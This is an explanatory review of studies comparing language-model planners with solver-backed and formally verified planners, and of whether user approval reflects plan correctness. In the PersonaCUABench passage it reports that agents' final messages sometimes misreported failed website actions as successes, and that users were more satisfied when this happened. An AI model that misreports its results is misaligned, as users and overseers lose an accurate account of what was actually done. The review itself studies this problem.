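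"Both" could instead mean 20 additional votes that counted equally for the two planners. Including them would reduce the difference to about 20 points. Users probably preferred LLMPlan, but the study can't show by how much.

It's also unclear exactly what users preferred, because the paper doesn't name the language model that LLMPlan used in these sessions or report whether users knew which planner had made each agenda.

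### Whether vague requests explain the votes

Li and colleagues attribute the result to LLMPlan's ability to handle vagueness. Users made 113 requests for changes, and the table shows how many of each type have a positive verdict:

| Type of request | Number | Example | LLMPlan | SymPlan+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | 59 | "shorten my lunch to 30 minutes" | 36 (61%) | 24 (41%) |
| Open-ended | 40 | "schedule meal breaks" | 29 (73%) | 18 (45%) |
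| Complex | 14 | "I need to break up the demos into two meetings" | 7 (50%) | 5 (36%) |

The paper's introduction describes 47% of the users' constraints as vague and open-ended, but only 35% of the requests are open-ended. The higher figure seems to include the complex requests, which were clear but took several steps to carry out.

Vagueness doesn't seem to have been the solver's main difficulty, because SymPlan+ received a slightly smaller share of positive verdicts on well-defined requests than on open-ended ones. LLMPlan received 25 more positive verdicts than SymPlan+ in total, and 12 of those came from well-defined requests. Its lead was 20 percentage points on well-defined requests and 27.5 on open-ended ones. With so few requests, the margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 27 points, so the difference isn't evidence that vagueness mattered.

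The verdicts are also doubtful. Each planner has 113, one for every request, but users cast only 44 votes on LLMPlan and 42 on SymPlan+. Li and colleagues don't explain how they assigned votes to requests. They may have applied each user's vote on the final plan to every request from that session.

Suppose Marta asks for lunch at noon, a longer run and a relaxed afternoon, and then votes against the plan because the afternoon is too full. All three requests would count as failures, although the planner handled two of them properly. Copying votes this way would hide real differences between types of request, so the table can't rule out the vagueness explanation either. Copying would also give more weight to users who made many requests, which may be why 64% of LLMPlan's verdicts are positive in this table, compared with 70.5% of its votes.

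### The extractor and the constraint language

SymPlan+ may have lost votes because its solver often didn't receive the user's request in a usable form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extractor and the constraint language limit how well SymPlan+ can respond to users, but they don't report how often the extractor was right. Users made an average of 2.8 requests per session, so even an extractor with an independent 80% chance of handling each one correctly would get at least one wrong in 47% of sessions.

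The constraint language covers only clock times, durations and the order of two events. It can't express one of the complex requests, which was for at least five minutes between events. A solver could easily meet that request by starting each event at least five minutes after the previous one ends. To split the demos into two meetings, someone has to replace one event with two, which the solver can then schedule as usual. A few messages were requests that no scheduler could handle. For example, one user mentioned rain at around 10 a.m. and asked what to prepare.

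Better extractors soon became possible. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024), another project at Meta, trained a language model to translate travel requests into a symbolic form for a solver. About 91% of its translations matched the correct version exactly, and the whole system took about five seconds to produce an itinerary. At that rate, a session with 2.8 requests would contain a mistake 23% of the time instead of 47%. But software generated the requests in that test, so they were probably easier to translate than what people typed in Li and colleagues' study.

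SymPlan+ also kept the objective of finishing early. Its agendas may have packed events together as tightly as the suggested hours allowed, and users may have disliked that even when the extraction was correct. The study can't separate this effect from extraction errors because it didn't test a version with a better extractor or a different objective.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published a replication of the user study. Systems with a solver or an optimiser have often done better in later comparisons, but those comparisons differ from Li and colleagues' study in other ways.

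In *ITINERA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked 464 users and 33 travel-agency assistants to compare itineraries for one-day city walks. GPT-4 wrote one itinerary alone. For the other, language models interpreted the request, an optimiser put suitable places in an efficient order, and GPT-4 chose among them and wrote the itinerary. Users gave the system with the optimiser an average of 3.5 for matching their request, compared with 2.6 for GPT-4 alone, and also rated it higher for the choice of places and the itinerary as a whole.

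However, ITINERA also had its own database of places, which GPT-4 alone did not. In a separate test with GPT-4 as the judge, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the database without the optimiser. This version matched the request better than plain GPT-4 in 71% of comparisons, compared with 72% for the full system. The optimiser mainly shortened the walks. It cut the extra distance per place, relative to the shortest possible route, from 240 metres to 86. Users may therefore have preferred ITINERA more for its places than for its optimisation.

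*TRIP-PAL* (2024) compared GPT-4 with a system that combines a language model and an automated planner. As trips grew longer or included more places, the utility of GPT-4's plans, a calculated measure of their value to the traveller, fell well below that of the combined system's plans. This shows that the combined system was better at optimising a known measure, but not that travellers would notice or prefer the result.

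*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite result to Li and colleagues' votes. The researchers showed 30 people plans for a robot carrying balls between rooms. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.7 for a classical planner and 4.0 for GPT-4o, then 6.3 and 3.9 after participants learned whether the plans were correct. But the researchers had arranged for all of the classical planner's plans to be correct and half of GPT-4o's to be wrong. The puzzles also specified every ball's destination, so a planner had no unstated wishes to infer.

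## Whether user satisfaction follows from correctness

In the day-planning study, 70.5% of the votes on the language model were positive, compared with 40.5% for the solver-backed planner, although the solver's agendas satisfied more of the stated constraints in tests. In the ball-carrying puzzles, people trusted the planner that was always correct. The results differ partly because people could see some mistakes and not others, and partly because the researchers measured different things:

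| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a plan | Do you like this plan? | Problems that appear only when someone follows it |
| Usability or workload questionnaire | Was the tool easy to use? | Whether the plan is any good |
| Trust rating | Would you rely on this planner? | Mistakes the person hasn't noticed |
| Choice between two plans | Which plan will help you more? | Whether it does help |
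| Task success | Did the person get the right result? | Wishes outside the definition of success |

### One solver, three interfaces

In *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay asked 30 people to plan ship routes in the Gulf of Mexico. Each person used three interfaces, in random order:

- **Manual control.** The user clicks on the map and the ship sails there in a straight line, so the user has to steer it round land.
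- **Menus.** The user selects the places to visit, their order and how the ship should travel. A solver orders the stops, and a path-finding algorithm draws the route.
- **Free text.** The user types a request. GPT-4 translates it into code for the same solver and path-finder, and another step explains the code to the user.

Participants watched a video of a target route instead of reading a description, which they could have copied into the text interface. They had up to five attempts to reproduce the plan on each map. After doing five types of task with one interface, they rated its usability from 0 to 100 and how much effort it had taken.

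| | Manual | Menus | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (higher is better) | 73.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 30.1 | 26.4 | 15.8 |
| Travel time divided by that of the target route | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Attempts per plan | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong plans, out of 150 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

Usability scores didn't rise with route quality. Menus and free text led to equally fast routes and about as many wrong plans, but free text scored almost 15 points higher for usability. Manual routes took 60% longer to travel than those planned with menus, yet manual control scored slightly higher than menus. The travel times exclude wrong plans.

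The menus and the text interface shared a solver, so the solver can't explain the 15-point gap. Ease of use may explain only part of it. Two of the five task types involved the furthest location or every place on one side of the start. The menus had no option for either, so a participant who wanted all the cities to the east had to pick them out one by one. Because people rated each interface only once, after all five task types, the ratings don't show whether free text would still have scored higher on tasks that suited the menus. Some participants preferred the menus because they could see every setting.

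GPT-4 misread about 5% of the attempts. For example, it sometimes took "Go to Fish A, B, C" to mean any one of the three sites, and the solver then found a good route for the wrong request. Users could catch such errors because they had seen the target route. Errors about wishes they had never put into words would have been harder to catch, but the experiment didn't include any such wishes. Marta has no target to compare a plan against, so her satisfaction with it is weaker evidence that the planner understood her.

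### Trust when mistakes are visible

The ball-carrying study by Chen, Yang and colleagues tested four planners: the classical planner and plain GPT-4o described earlier, a version of GPT-4o with explanations, and one that let people request a rewrite. Each of the 30 participants saw two plans from each planner, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and accepted or rejected each plan. All three GPT-4o versions were right half the time.

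| Planner | Trust, before and after feedback or a rewrite | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.7 → 6.3 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 → 3.9 | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanations | No significant difference from GPT-4o | 88% |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 4.1 → 4.5 | 69% |

Correctness had the largest effect on trust, which was possible because participants could check each puzzle plan by tracing it step by step. Without feedback on the plan they were assessing, they judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting every plan.

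The 88% for explanations is less impressive than it looks, because participants read whether the plan was correct before deciding and still made the wrong decision 12% of the time. The researchers also prepared the explanations by hand, whereas a model explaining its own plan may present a mistake as correct.

In the rewriting version, participants chose one of two steps and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that step. They trusted this version slightly more than plain GPT-4o, although it was no more reliable, and they judged its plans least accurately. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may assume a planner corrects itself when they can ask for a revision. This is only a hint, because neither difference was statistically significant. Participants also learned whether plain GPT-4o's plans were right, but not whether the rewritten plans were. Plain GPT-4o's trust score of 3.9 therefore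 reflects learning that some plans were wrong, unlike the rewriting version's 4.5.

If the effect is real, a chatbot that readily revises Marta's agenda could gain her trust without improving the agenda. The effect wouldn't fully explain the votes in the day-planning study, because users could ask both planners for changes.

### Plans that people prefer and plans that help them

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell which plan will help them. The plans were instructions for answering a question, such as which fact to look up first. The 126 participants worked on 300 questions, half maths and half trivia. Language models had written two plans for each question.

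Participants first chose which of two plans they expected to be more helpful. The software then assigned them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and they followed it using a calculator or a web search. They had three minutes per question. The researchers collected 5,584 choices and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. One plan might therefore look better only because more skilful people happened to get it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of the items together. The probability of a correct answer is

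P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If γ and θ are both 1, someone succeeds 73% of the time when β is 0 and 27% of the time when β is 2. The researchers also took into account how quickly people reached correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β is the more helpful.

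The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 150 questions of each kind, the margin of error is about 8 points, so preferences may have predicted helpfulness slightly or not at all.

The estimates of helpfulness are uncertain too, since people followed each plan only eight or nine times on average. If the estimates are right about which plan is better 75% of the time, a true agreement of 60% would be measured as 55%. But in a second comparison, which doesn't depend on these estimates, people who happened to receive the plan they had preferred were rarely more accurate or faster than people who received the other one.

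Simple features such as length and wording explained 12–14% of the variation in people's preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. People preferred plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter trivia plans did tend to help.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one case, the question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second, but five people who followed it searched for that phrase and landed on an irrelevant page about the film *John Carter*. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

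The step about the box office hit isn't obviously wrong, and its weakness appeared only when people used the search tool. This was typical, since most failures in a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and by a GPT-4o agent came from carrying out a correct step badly. Marta could similarly approve an agenda that leaves fifteen minutes between her run and her meeting, and find out tomorrow that she needs twenty-five.

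These results apply less well to matters of taste. A trivia question has a right answer, and a user's preference for a plan doesn't make the plan more likely to produce that answer. But if Marta simply likes running at noon, her preference is part of what makes a noon run a good plan. Her vote for an agenda is better evidence that it suits her than that it will work.

### How much approval says about a plan

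How much Marta's approval says about whether a plan is right depends on how often she would have approved a wrong one:

odds after approval = odds before × P(approves | right) / P(approves | wrong).

Suppose 80% of the agendas a user gets from her planner are right. If she approves right agendas 1.4 times as often as wrong ones, her approval raises the probability that an agenda is right to about 85%. If she approves both equally often, the probability stays at 80%.

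Three studies provide enough data to calculate this ratio. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent's plans were perfect for three tasks and flawed for the other three, which were riskier.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The raters didn't know whether the agent had done what the customer needed. They rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5%), almost exactly the failure rate for all 150.

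For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed people answers to difficult science and maths exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Groups of 25 saw the answers either alone or with different kinds of explanation.

| What people judged | Approved when right | Approved when wrong | Ratio |
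|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for everyday tasks (He and colleagues) | 87% | 87% | 1.0 |
| Customer-service conversations (Bodhwani and colleagues) | 27% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Exam answers alone (Palod and colleagues) | 60% | 54% | 1.1 |
| Exam answers with an argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Exam answers with arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

The first row covers people who couldn't edit the plans. For people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who hadn't answered any questions, the ratio was 1.6, perhaps because they had the requirements in front of them. None of these ratios would change Marta's estimate much.

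Judgments seem to follow correctness more closely when the judge sees more of the evidence. In He and colleagues' study, the correlation between plan quality and trust was 0.06 when people had seen only the plan, and 0.26 after the agent had carried it out. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two language-model judges on a larger set of conversations, 40% of which had failed. Of the conversations approved by a judge that saw only the conversation, 33% had failed, compared with 20% of those approved by a judge that also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions. However, the researchers also asked the second judge whether the agent had resolved the problem, and the first only how the conversation felt, so the question may matter as much as the evidence.

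Letting people edit a plan doesn't reliably make it correct. In a study by He and colleagues, editing raised the worst plan only from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and lowered the perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who can't tell which plans are flawed will also introduce errors into good ones.

Users mind broken rules when they notice them. Lee and colleagues found that satisfaction fell sharply when rules that users had marked as hard were broken. Marta can notice that her meeting is at 10:30 by comparing the agenda with her message, but she can't tell from the agenda that the post office is closed at 8:00, and she may not know that the day is too full until she has tried it.

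### Unstated wishes or a convincing presentation

A user may be more satisfied with a less correct plan because it meets wishes that nobody wrote down. In that case, the satisfaction is justified and the measure of correctness is incomplete. The user may instead be satisfied because the answer was confident and well written, which would make their satisfaction weak evidence of the plan's quality.

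*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) provides some evidence for the first reading. It tested nine AI models on 74 website tasks, such as sending an offer to a freelancer. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who rephrased each task in their own words and rated the result. Even when an agent met every requirement on the task's original list, these users gave it the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% for requests in the original wording. The list evidently didn't contain everything the users wanted. However, the rater had no character profile for the original requests, so those ratings may have been higher because there were no personal tastes to satisfy.

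The official measure of success could also be too strict. Some users asked for a draft or a chance to review before the agent did anything final. If the agent stopped at that point, the checking software incorrectly counted the task as failed, even though the agent had done what the user asked. The user would be right to be satisfied despite the failing score.

The same experiment also supports the second reading. Users believed that 56% of the failed website actions had succeeded, and that fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. Some of these failures were the justified stops. Among the other failures that had lowered a model's score, users were more satisfied when the agent's final message misreported the outcome (3.5 out of 5) than when it didn't (3.1).

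People's opinions of explanations show the same pattern. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study called 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful, compared with 72% of those that argued for and against, although the latter had the better ratio in the table. But the case against one-sided explanations is weaker than the paper suggests. They raised approval of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, and each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, which gives a margin of error of around 10 points.

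Simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on a test of customer-service agents, and the simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did. Automatic scores based on rules had no relation to the quality the real users perceived. This could be because the rules omit what people care about, or because people don't notice when an agent breaks the rules.

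The votes in the day-planning study are equally hard to interpret. On real users' days, GPT-4's agendas violated common sense only slightly less often than the solver's agendas with suggested hours, so common expectations about meals and working hours probably don't explain GPT-4's 30-point lead in the votes. Users' personal wishes might explain it, but nobody recorded them.

A follow-up experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would show users agendas from both planners in the same plain table, with no other text, and ask them to vote when they see the agenda and again after living through the day. The language model's lead should shrink in the first vote if it came from presentation, and remain in the second if the agendas met wishes that users hadn't stated.

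## Combining checked rules with judged preferences

A program can check that Marta's meeting starts at 10:00, but whether her day is "not too rushed" is a matter of judgement. In U-Define, a system built by Lee and colleagues, the user marks each requirement as hard or soft. A model checker tests the plan against the hard requirements, and a language model rates it on the soft ones. Other systems divide the work between language models and formal tools differently, but all of them rely on at least one step that no program verifies.

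### From a marked rule to a verdict

Lee and colleagues use the example of a parent planning a week in Venice. The children must wear flotation devices in the water, which is a hard rule, and the family would like a relaxing pace, which is a soft one. U-Define works as follows:

1. The user types each rule in plain language and marks it as hard or soft.
2. LLaMA 7B, a small language model trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, translates each hard rule into temporal logic. GPT-4 then rewrites the formula in the notation of PRISM, the model checker.
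3. The system translates the result back into plain language. The user accepts it, or deletes the rule and tries another wording.
4. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans.
5. GPT-4 also translates each plan into PRISM's notation, and the model checker lists the hard rules that the plan breaks.
6. GPT-4 gives each plan one to five stars for the soft rules, with an explanation.
7. The user picks a plan, changes the rules or asks for revisions, and the system repeats the checks.

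The model checker therefore tests a translation of the plan against a translation of the rule. If GPT-4 leaves an afternoon swim out of the translated plan, the plan will appear to satisfy the flotation rule even if the swim breaks it.

Unlike a solver, U-Define also doesn't search for a plan that satisfies every hard rule. All three candidates may break some, in which case U-Define ranks the one with the fewest violations first. Because this count treats all hard rules alike, a plan that breaks only one rule, by skipping a child's diabetes medication, would rank above a plan that breaks two rules about museum visits.

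### What the 83% measures

Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translating rules into temporal logic. This figure measures how closely each formula's text resembles that of a formula written by a researcher. It is based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

Two formulas can be written almost identically and still mean different things. The block-puzzle formulas □(red → ○yellow) and □(red → ◇yellow) differ in one of 14 characters, so they are 93% similar, but the second accepts plans that break the user's rule. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses the more meaningful test of whether a formula is logically equivalent to the expected one. Scores can be much lower when researchers judge meaning. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements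 correctly.

The errors that Lee and colleagues list are more informative than the percentage they report. In 36 rules from their user study, they found no wrong temporal operators, but they found 13 wrong names, four names with unnecessary additions and four formulas that lacked an "and" or "or". Up to 21 of the 36 rules therefore contained an error. A wrong name matters because the model checker can apply a rule to a plan only if both use the same names. A missing "and" changes the meaning of the rule. For example, one participant wanted the cook to get a snack while cooking, which is ◇(cooking ∧ snack), but the model wrote ◇snack, which a snack after dinner would satisfy.

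The plan translations scored 97.4%, but the sample was only three plans with 55 steps in total, and none of the translations was perfect. In one, dicing tomatoes and basil became "mixing", so a rule about chopping would not have applied to that step.

### Approving a rule in plain language

Translating a formula back into words is meant to let people catch such errors without reading logic. The group's earlier system, *VeriPlan* (2025), showed a checkbox beside each back-translated rule and enforced only the rules the user ticked.

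The back-translation can hide the error, though. VeriPlan's language model filled in templates that the researchers had written. With brackets added to make it readable, the template for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. is

□((Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → ◇party).

This formula should have no ◇. Because ◇ means "now or later", a party on Thursday satisfies it. A language model could easily translate the formula back as "There is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m.", and the user would tick the box.

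*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses the structure of the formula to produce a precise sentence. For the dinner party, this should give something like "at or after 6 p.m. on Wednesday", so the user has a chance to spot the mistake. The paper also treats translating the request accurately and matching what the user intended as separate goals, because the user may need to revise the original request.

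Another option is to have a language model compare the back-translation with the request. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a model scores the logic, the order of events, the time limits and the overall match out of 100. The system withholds the formula if the average is too low. One translation got 95 for logic but 40 for time limits, and the system withheld it. This saves the user work, but the model can compare the formula only with what the user wrote, so it can't detect a requirement the user forgot to include.

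People may also misunderstand what a rule permits even when it is written in plain English. In the capture-the-flag experiment described earlier, participants judged specifications no more accurately in English than in raw logic. Some U-Define users approved their translated rules but later found that the system had misinterpreted one.

### Hard rules, soft rules or both

Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people through university mailing lists. Each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system, in random order: the full version, one with only soft rules, one with only hard rules, and one with neither. The table compares the other versions with the full one. "Corrections" are the times a participant went back to fix a constraint.

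| Version | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type of rule | Lower | Lower | More |
| Hard rules only | Lower | Lower | Fewer |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | No significant difference | More |

Adding soft rules to hard ones clearly improved people's opinion of the system. The main evidence for adding hard rules to soft ones is the number of corrections. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

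Participants said they made fewer corrections because the hard rules saved them from checking the plan themselves. Waiting for the model checker may also have reduced corrections, since each check took about three minutes and a 15-minute session had time for only about five. People made the fewest corrections with hard rules alone, but they liked that version less than the full one, so a low number of corrections doesn't necessarily mean the plan was good. The study didn't measure whether the final plans followed the rules.

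In interviews, nine of the 12 people were satisfied with how the hard rules performed, especially after switching a rule on and off to see whether it made a difference. But six were particularly frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation. One called it a "deal breaker" that the system kept failing to check a single rule. People were much more tolerant of broken soft rules.

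The star ratings were less popular. Five participants found the explanations wordy or more like opinions than useful information, and another five said the explanations had little effect on which plan they chose. One participant was puzzled that a plan could get five stars and still break hard rules. This can happen because the language model rates a plan only on the soft rules.

The earlier VeriPlan let users set the strictness of each rule on a slider from 0 to 100%. The program checked a sample of the rules, and a lower setting made a rule less likely to be in the sample. Users found it hard to choose a number and to understand its effect, so U-Define has just two categories, hard and soft. Five participants changed a rule from soft to hard after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it.

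### Experts' rules

In a second study, six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, used U-Define for a planning task from their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules, such as deadlines, budgets and regulations, and often left the soft rules blank.

Many of the experts' hard rules didn't fit temporal logic. Checking a $3,500 budget requires addition, and checking for "at least one faculty speaker" requires counting. Allowing a month for a permit to arrive requires a measure of time, which a simple temporal network has but LTL doesn't. U-Define failed to verify the experts' rules more often than the first group's, and the experts rated its performance lower.

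They also struggled to list all their rules, because they followed many without thinking. Some had expected the system to know the conventions of their profession, but it treated an academic year as twelve months long and allowed a week for installing a toilet, which usually takes a day. Four of the six simplified their tasks as a result. Five suggested templates for recurring rules.

### MeetMate turns requests into code

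MeetMate, the scheduling system built by Lawless and colleagues, has a program choose the meeting time. The user enters the attendees, duration and time frame in a form, and then asks for changes by chat. For each preference, a language model writes a short Python function, f, which returns 1 for a suitable time and 0 for an unsuitable one. The program then tries every possible time and returns the one with the highest score:

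t* = argmax Σ wᵢ fᵢ(t).

The weights, w, ensure that a more important preference always outweighs the less important ones. The language model sets the order of importance from the user's wording. In one example, it ranked a preference first when the wording included "need" and fourth when it included "if possible". Users couldn't see the ranking.

Before writing a function, the model checks whether the system has the necessary information. For example, the system can't encode "meet in a free conference room" because it has no access to room bookings. GPT-4 got this check right about 80% of the time on preferences from the diary study of meeting requests. It can also wrongly refuse a request that the system could handle. When one user asked to meet between 2 and 3 p.m. because it would be sunny, the system refused because it had no weather data, even though it didn't need that data to encode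 the time.

Lawless and colleagues compared the functions with versions written by software developers. With GPT-4, 97.2% of the functions ran. Of the times the functions accepted, 95.8% were suitable (precision), and they accepted 94.0% of all suitable times (recall). Low precision means the code is too loose, and low recall means it is too strict. Precision and recall both leave out functions that didn't run, and a high average can include a few functions that are completely wrong.

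Ten people then tried MeetMate on tasks that Lawless and colleagues had mostly designed to be difficult. The participants praised how easily they could state preferences, and seven preferred to see several suggestions at once. The system, which used the older GPT-3, made 14 errors. Six came from faulty logic in the code. For example, one function accepted only times before 11 a.m. when the user had asked for a start after 11. When another function reversed a 24-hour limit, the participant assumed the system was calculating the limit in some other way. Lawless and colleagues don't report success rates, because they designed the sessions to provoke reactions.

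MeetMate guarantees the best-scoring time under its functions, but nothing verifies that the functions match the request. Users can fairly easily check one proposed time against what they asked for. Checking an agenda with many events takes more work, and if a function is too strict, users may never see a better option.

### HERACLEs asks when several actions seem plausible

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, keep the logic formal and put only the details into plain language. Their robot planner, HERACLEs, accepts formulas such as

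◇pen ∧ (¬pen U (apple ∨ drink)).

In the formula, "pen", "apple" and "drink" stand for plain-language instructions, such as "Deliver the pen to D". The formula requires the robot to deliver the pen eventually, but only after it has delivered an apple or a drink. A symbolic planner picks the next instruction, and a language model chooses the robot's actions one at a time from a fixed list.

HERACLEs decides when to ask for help using *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. The researchers first collect calibration missions with known correct plans and record the lowest score the model gave to any correct action in each mission. Suppose they have 20 missions and want a 90% success rate. They set the threshold at the second-lowest recorded score. In a new mission, the lowest score for a correct action is equally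 likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21, so it has a 2 in 21 chance, or about 9.5%, of falling below the threshold. If it doesn't fall below, every correct action in the mission passes.

If only one action passes at a given step, the robot carries it out. If several pass, HERACLEs searches for another instruction that would advance the mission. If there is none, it prompts a person for help.

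The guarantee holds only if new missions are possible and come from the same distribution as the calibration missions. The symbolic planner must also find a solution whenever one exists, the robot must carry out every action correctly, and the person must always answer correctly. The success rate is an average over missions, so some kinds of mission may fail much more often than 10% of the time.

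Wang and colleagues tested HERACLEs on 111 simulated missions, using small models from 2023 and 2024. They compared it with KnowNo, an earlier planner that also uses conformal prediction but receives the whole mission in plain language.

| Model and target | Success of HERACLEs | Help rate, HERACLEs | Help rate, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2 13B, 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
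| Llama 3 8B, 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B, 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

Another test varied how much of the mission was formal. The robot had to deliver four objects in any order. When the formula listed four separate deliveries, the help rate was 10%. Combining two deliveries into one plain-language instruction raised the rate to 35%, combining three raised it to 50%, and combining all four, to 85%. Leaving more to ordinary language made the formula shorter but led to many more questions.

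The formula is the unverified step, and a person writes it by hand. If it lists the wrong deliveries, HERACLEs will reliably make them. Wang and colleagues leave translation from plain language to future work. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies conformal prediction to this translation, asking the user to choose between candidate answers when the model is uncertain. Users can set a target success rate for translation, but they still have to recognise the right answer.

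### SCLPlan works from an incomplete set of rules

Writing a complete PDDL domain for a household robot is often impractical, so Byrd, Rivera and colleagues built SCLPlan to work with a partial one (*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, 2025). An expert lists the preconditions and effects of the robot's actions as well as they can, and a language model translates the user's request into a formal goal.

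A symbolic planner first looks for a complete plan. If it fails, the language model suggests one action, and the program checks that action's preconditions. Suppose the model suggests taking a can from a closed drawer. The symbolic planner finds the missing step, opening the drawer, and the robot does that first.

On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-4o alone succeeded on 62%, compared with 97% when precondition checks were added and 99% with the full SCLPlan system. Byrd and colleagues also devised 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without an action called "cook". On these, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 31% to 75% with the checks and 94% with the full system. The symbolic planner could rarely find a complete plan for these tasks, so most of the benefit came from checking single actions. On a real robot, SCLPlan completed all ten tasks, while the language model alone completed five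 and the symbolic planner alone completed three.

The checks ensure that an action is possible under the expert's rules, but nothing verifies that the goal the language model writes is what the user wanted. If the symbolic planner finds a plan for a wrong goal and the robot carries it out, SCLPlan marks the task as complete.

### TRIP-PAL optimises facts supplied by a model

In *TRIP-PAL*, GPT-4 lists sights for a one-day trip, scores the popularity of each from 1 to 10, and gives the time needed to visit it. An optimal planner then finds the itinerary with the highest total popularity that fits into the day.

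GPT-4 had trouble using its own facts. When it wrote the itineraries itself, only 14 of 100 were valid, and 81 of the 86 invalid ones cut a visit short. One allowed 15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of three hours. Some violations were trivial, such as allowing an hour and a half at the Tower of London instead of two hours. But even when the researchers ignored all violations, the planner's itineraries scored higher in 79 of the 100 cases.

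The guarantee covers only the numbers the planner receives. Nothing verifies GPT-4's visiting times, and the travel times in the experiment were random values between 15 minutes and an hour. The planner's visit action has no condition for opening hours.

Popularity is also a poor substitute for a traveller's own preferences. The score rises with every extra stop, so the planner fitted in an average of 5.5 sights a day, compared with GPT-4's 4.2. Someone who wants a relaxed day may prefer the lower-scoring itinerary.

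### Matching the treatment to the requirement

The systems leave different things for the user to check:

| System | What the formal part guarantees | What remains unverified | What the user should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Define | Whether the translated plan satisfies the translated rules | Both translations and the star ratings | What each rule permits, and the original plan |
| MeetMate | The best-scoring time | The functions and their order of importance | The proposed time against each request |
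| HERACLEs | An average success rate, under its assumptions | The handwritten formula | The formula, and answers to the robot's questions |
| SCLPlan | That each action meets its listed preconditions | The goal and any missing preconditions | Whether the result is what they asked for |
| TRIP-PAL | The highest total score within the given times | The facts and scores | Opening hours, visiting times and pace |

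Marta could use several of these treatments to plan one day. Her meeting has an exact time, so she should enter it in a form or import it from her calendar. Then a language model doesn't have to translate it, and ordinary code can check the time. The same applies to budgets and head counts. Several of MeetMate's users wanted a form for requirements they already knew were fixed.

The requirement that she shower between her run and her meeting is a rule about order, so it suits temporal logic. To check the formula, she could read its translation back into plain language and also test it on a schedule that puts the shower after the meeting, which the program should reject.

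The planner should look up the hours on the post office's website and treat them as a hard rule. Marta may still need to check for a public holiday.

"Not too rushed" is the best candidate for a judged preference. A star rating could help sort many plans, but with only two or three she can judge the pace herself. If she realises while comparing them that she always wants fifteen minutes between events, she can make that a hard rule.

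Lee and colleagues suggest that systems show which part of a rule the model checker has verified and which part a language model has only estimated. That would help Marta decide what to check, but she should still check the meeting time herself, because a mistake would be serious and the check takes seconds. She also has to look for anything she forgot to mention, because none of these checks covers it.
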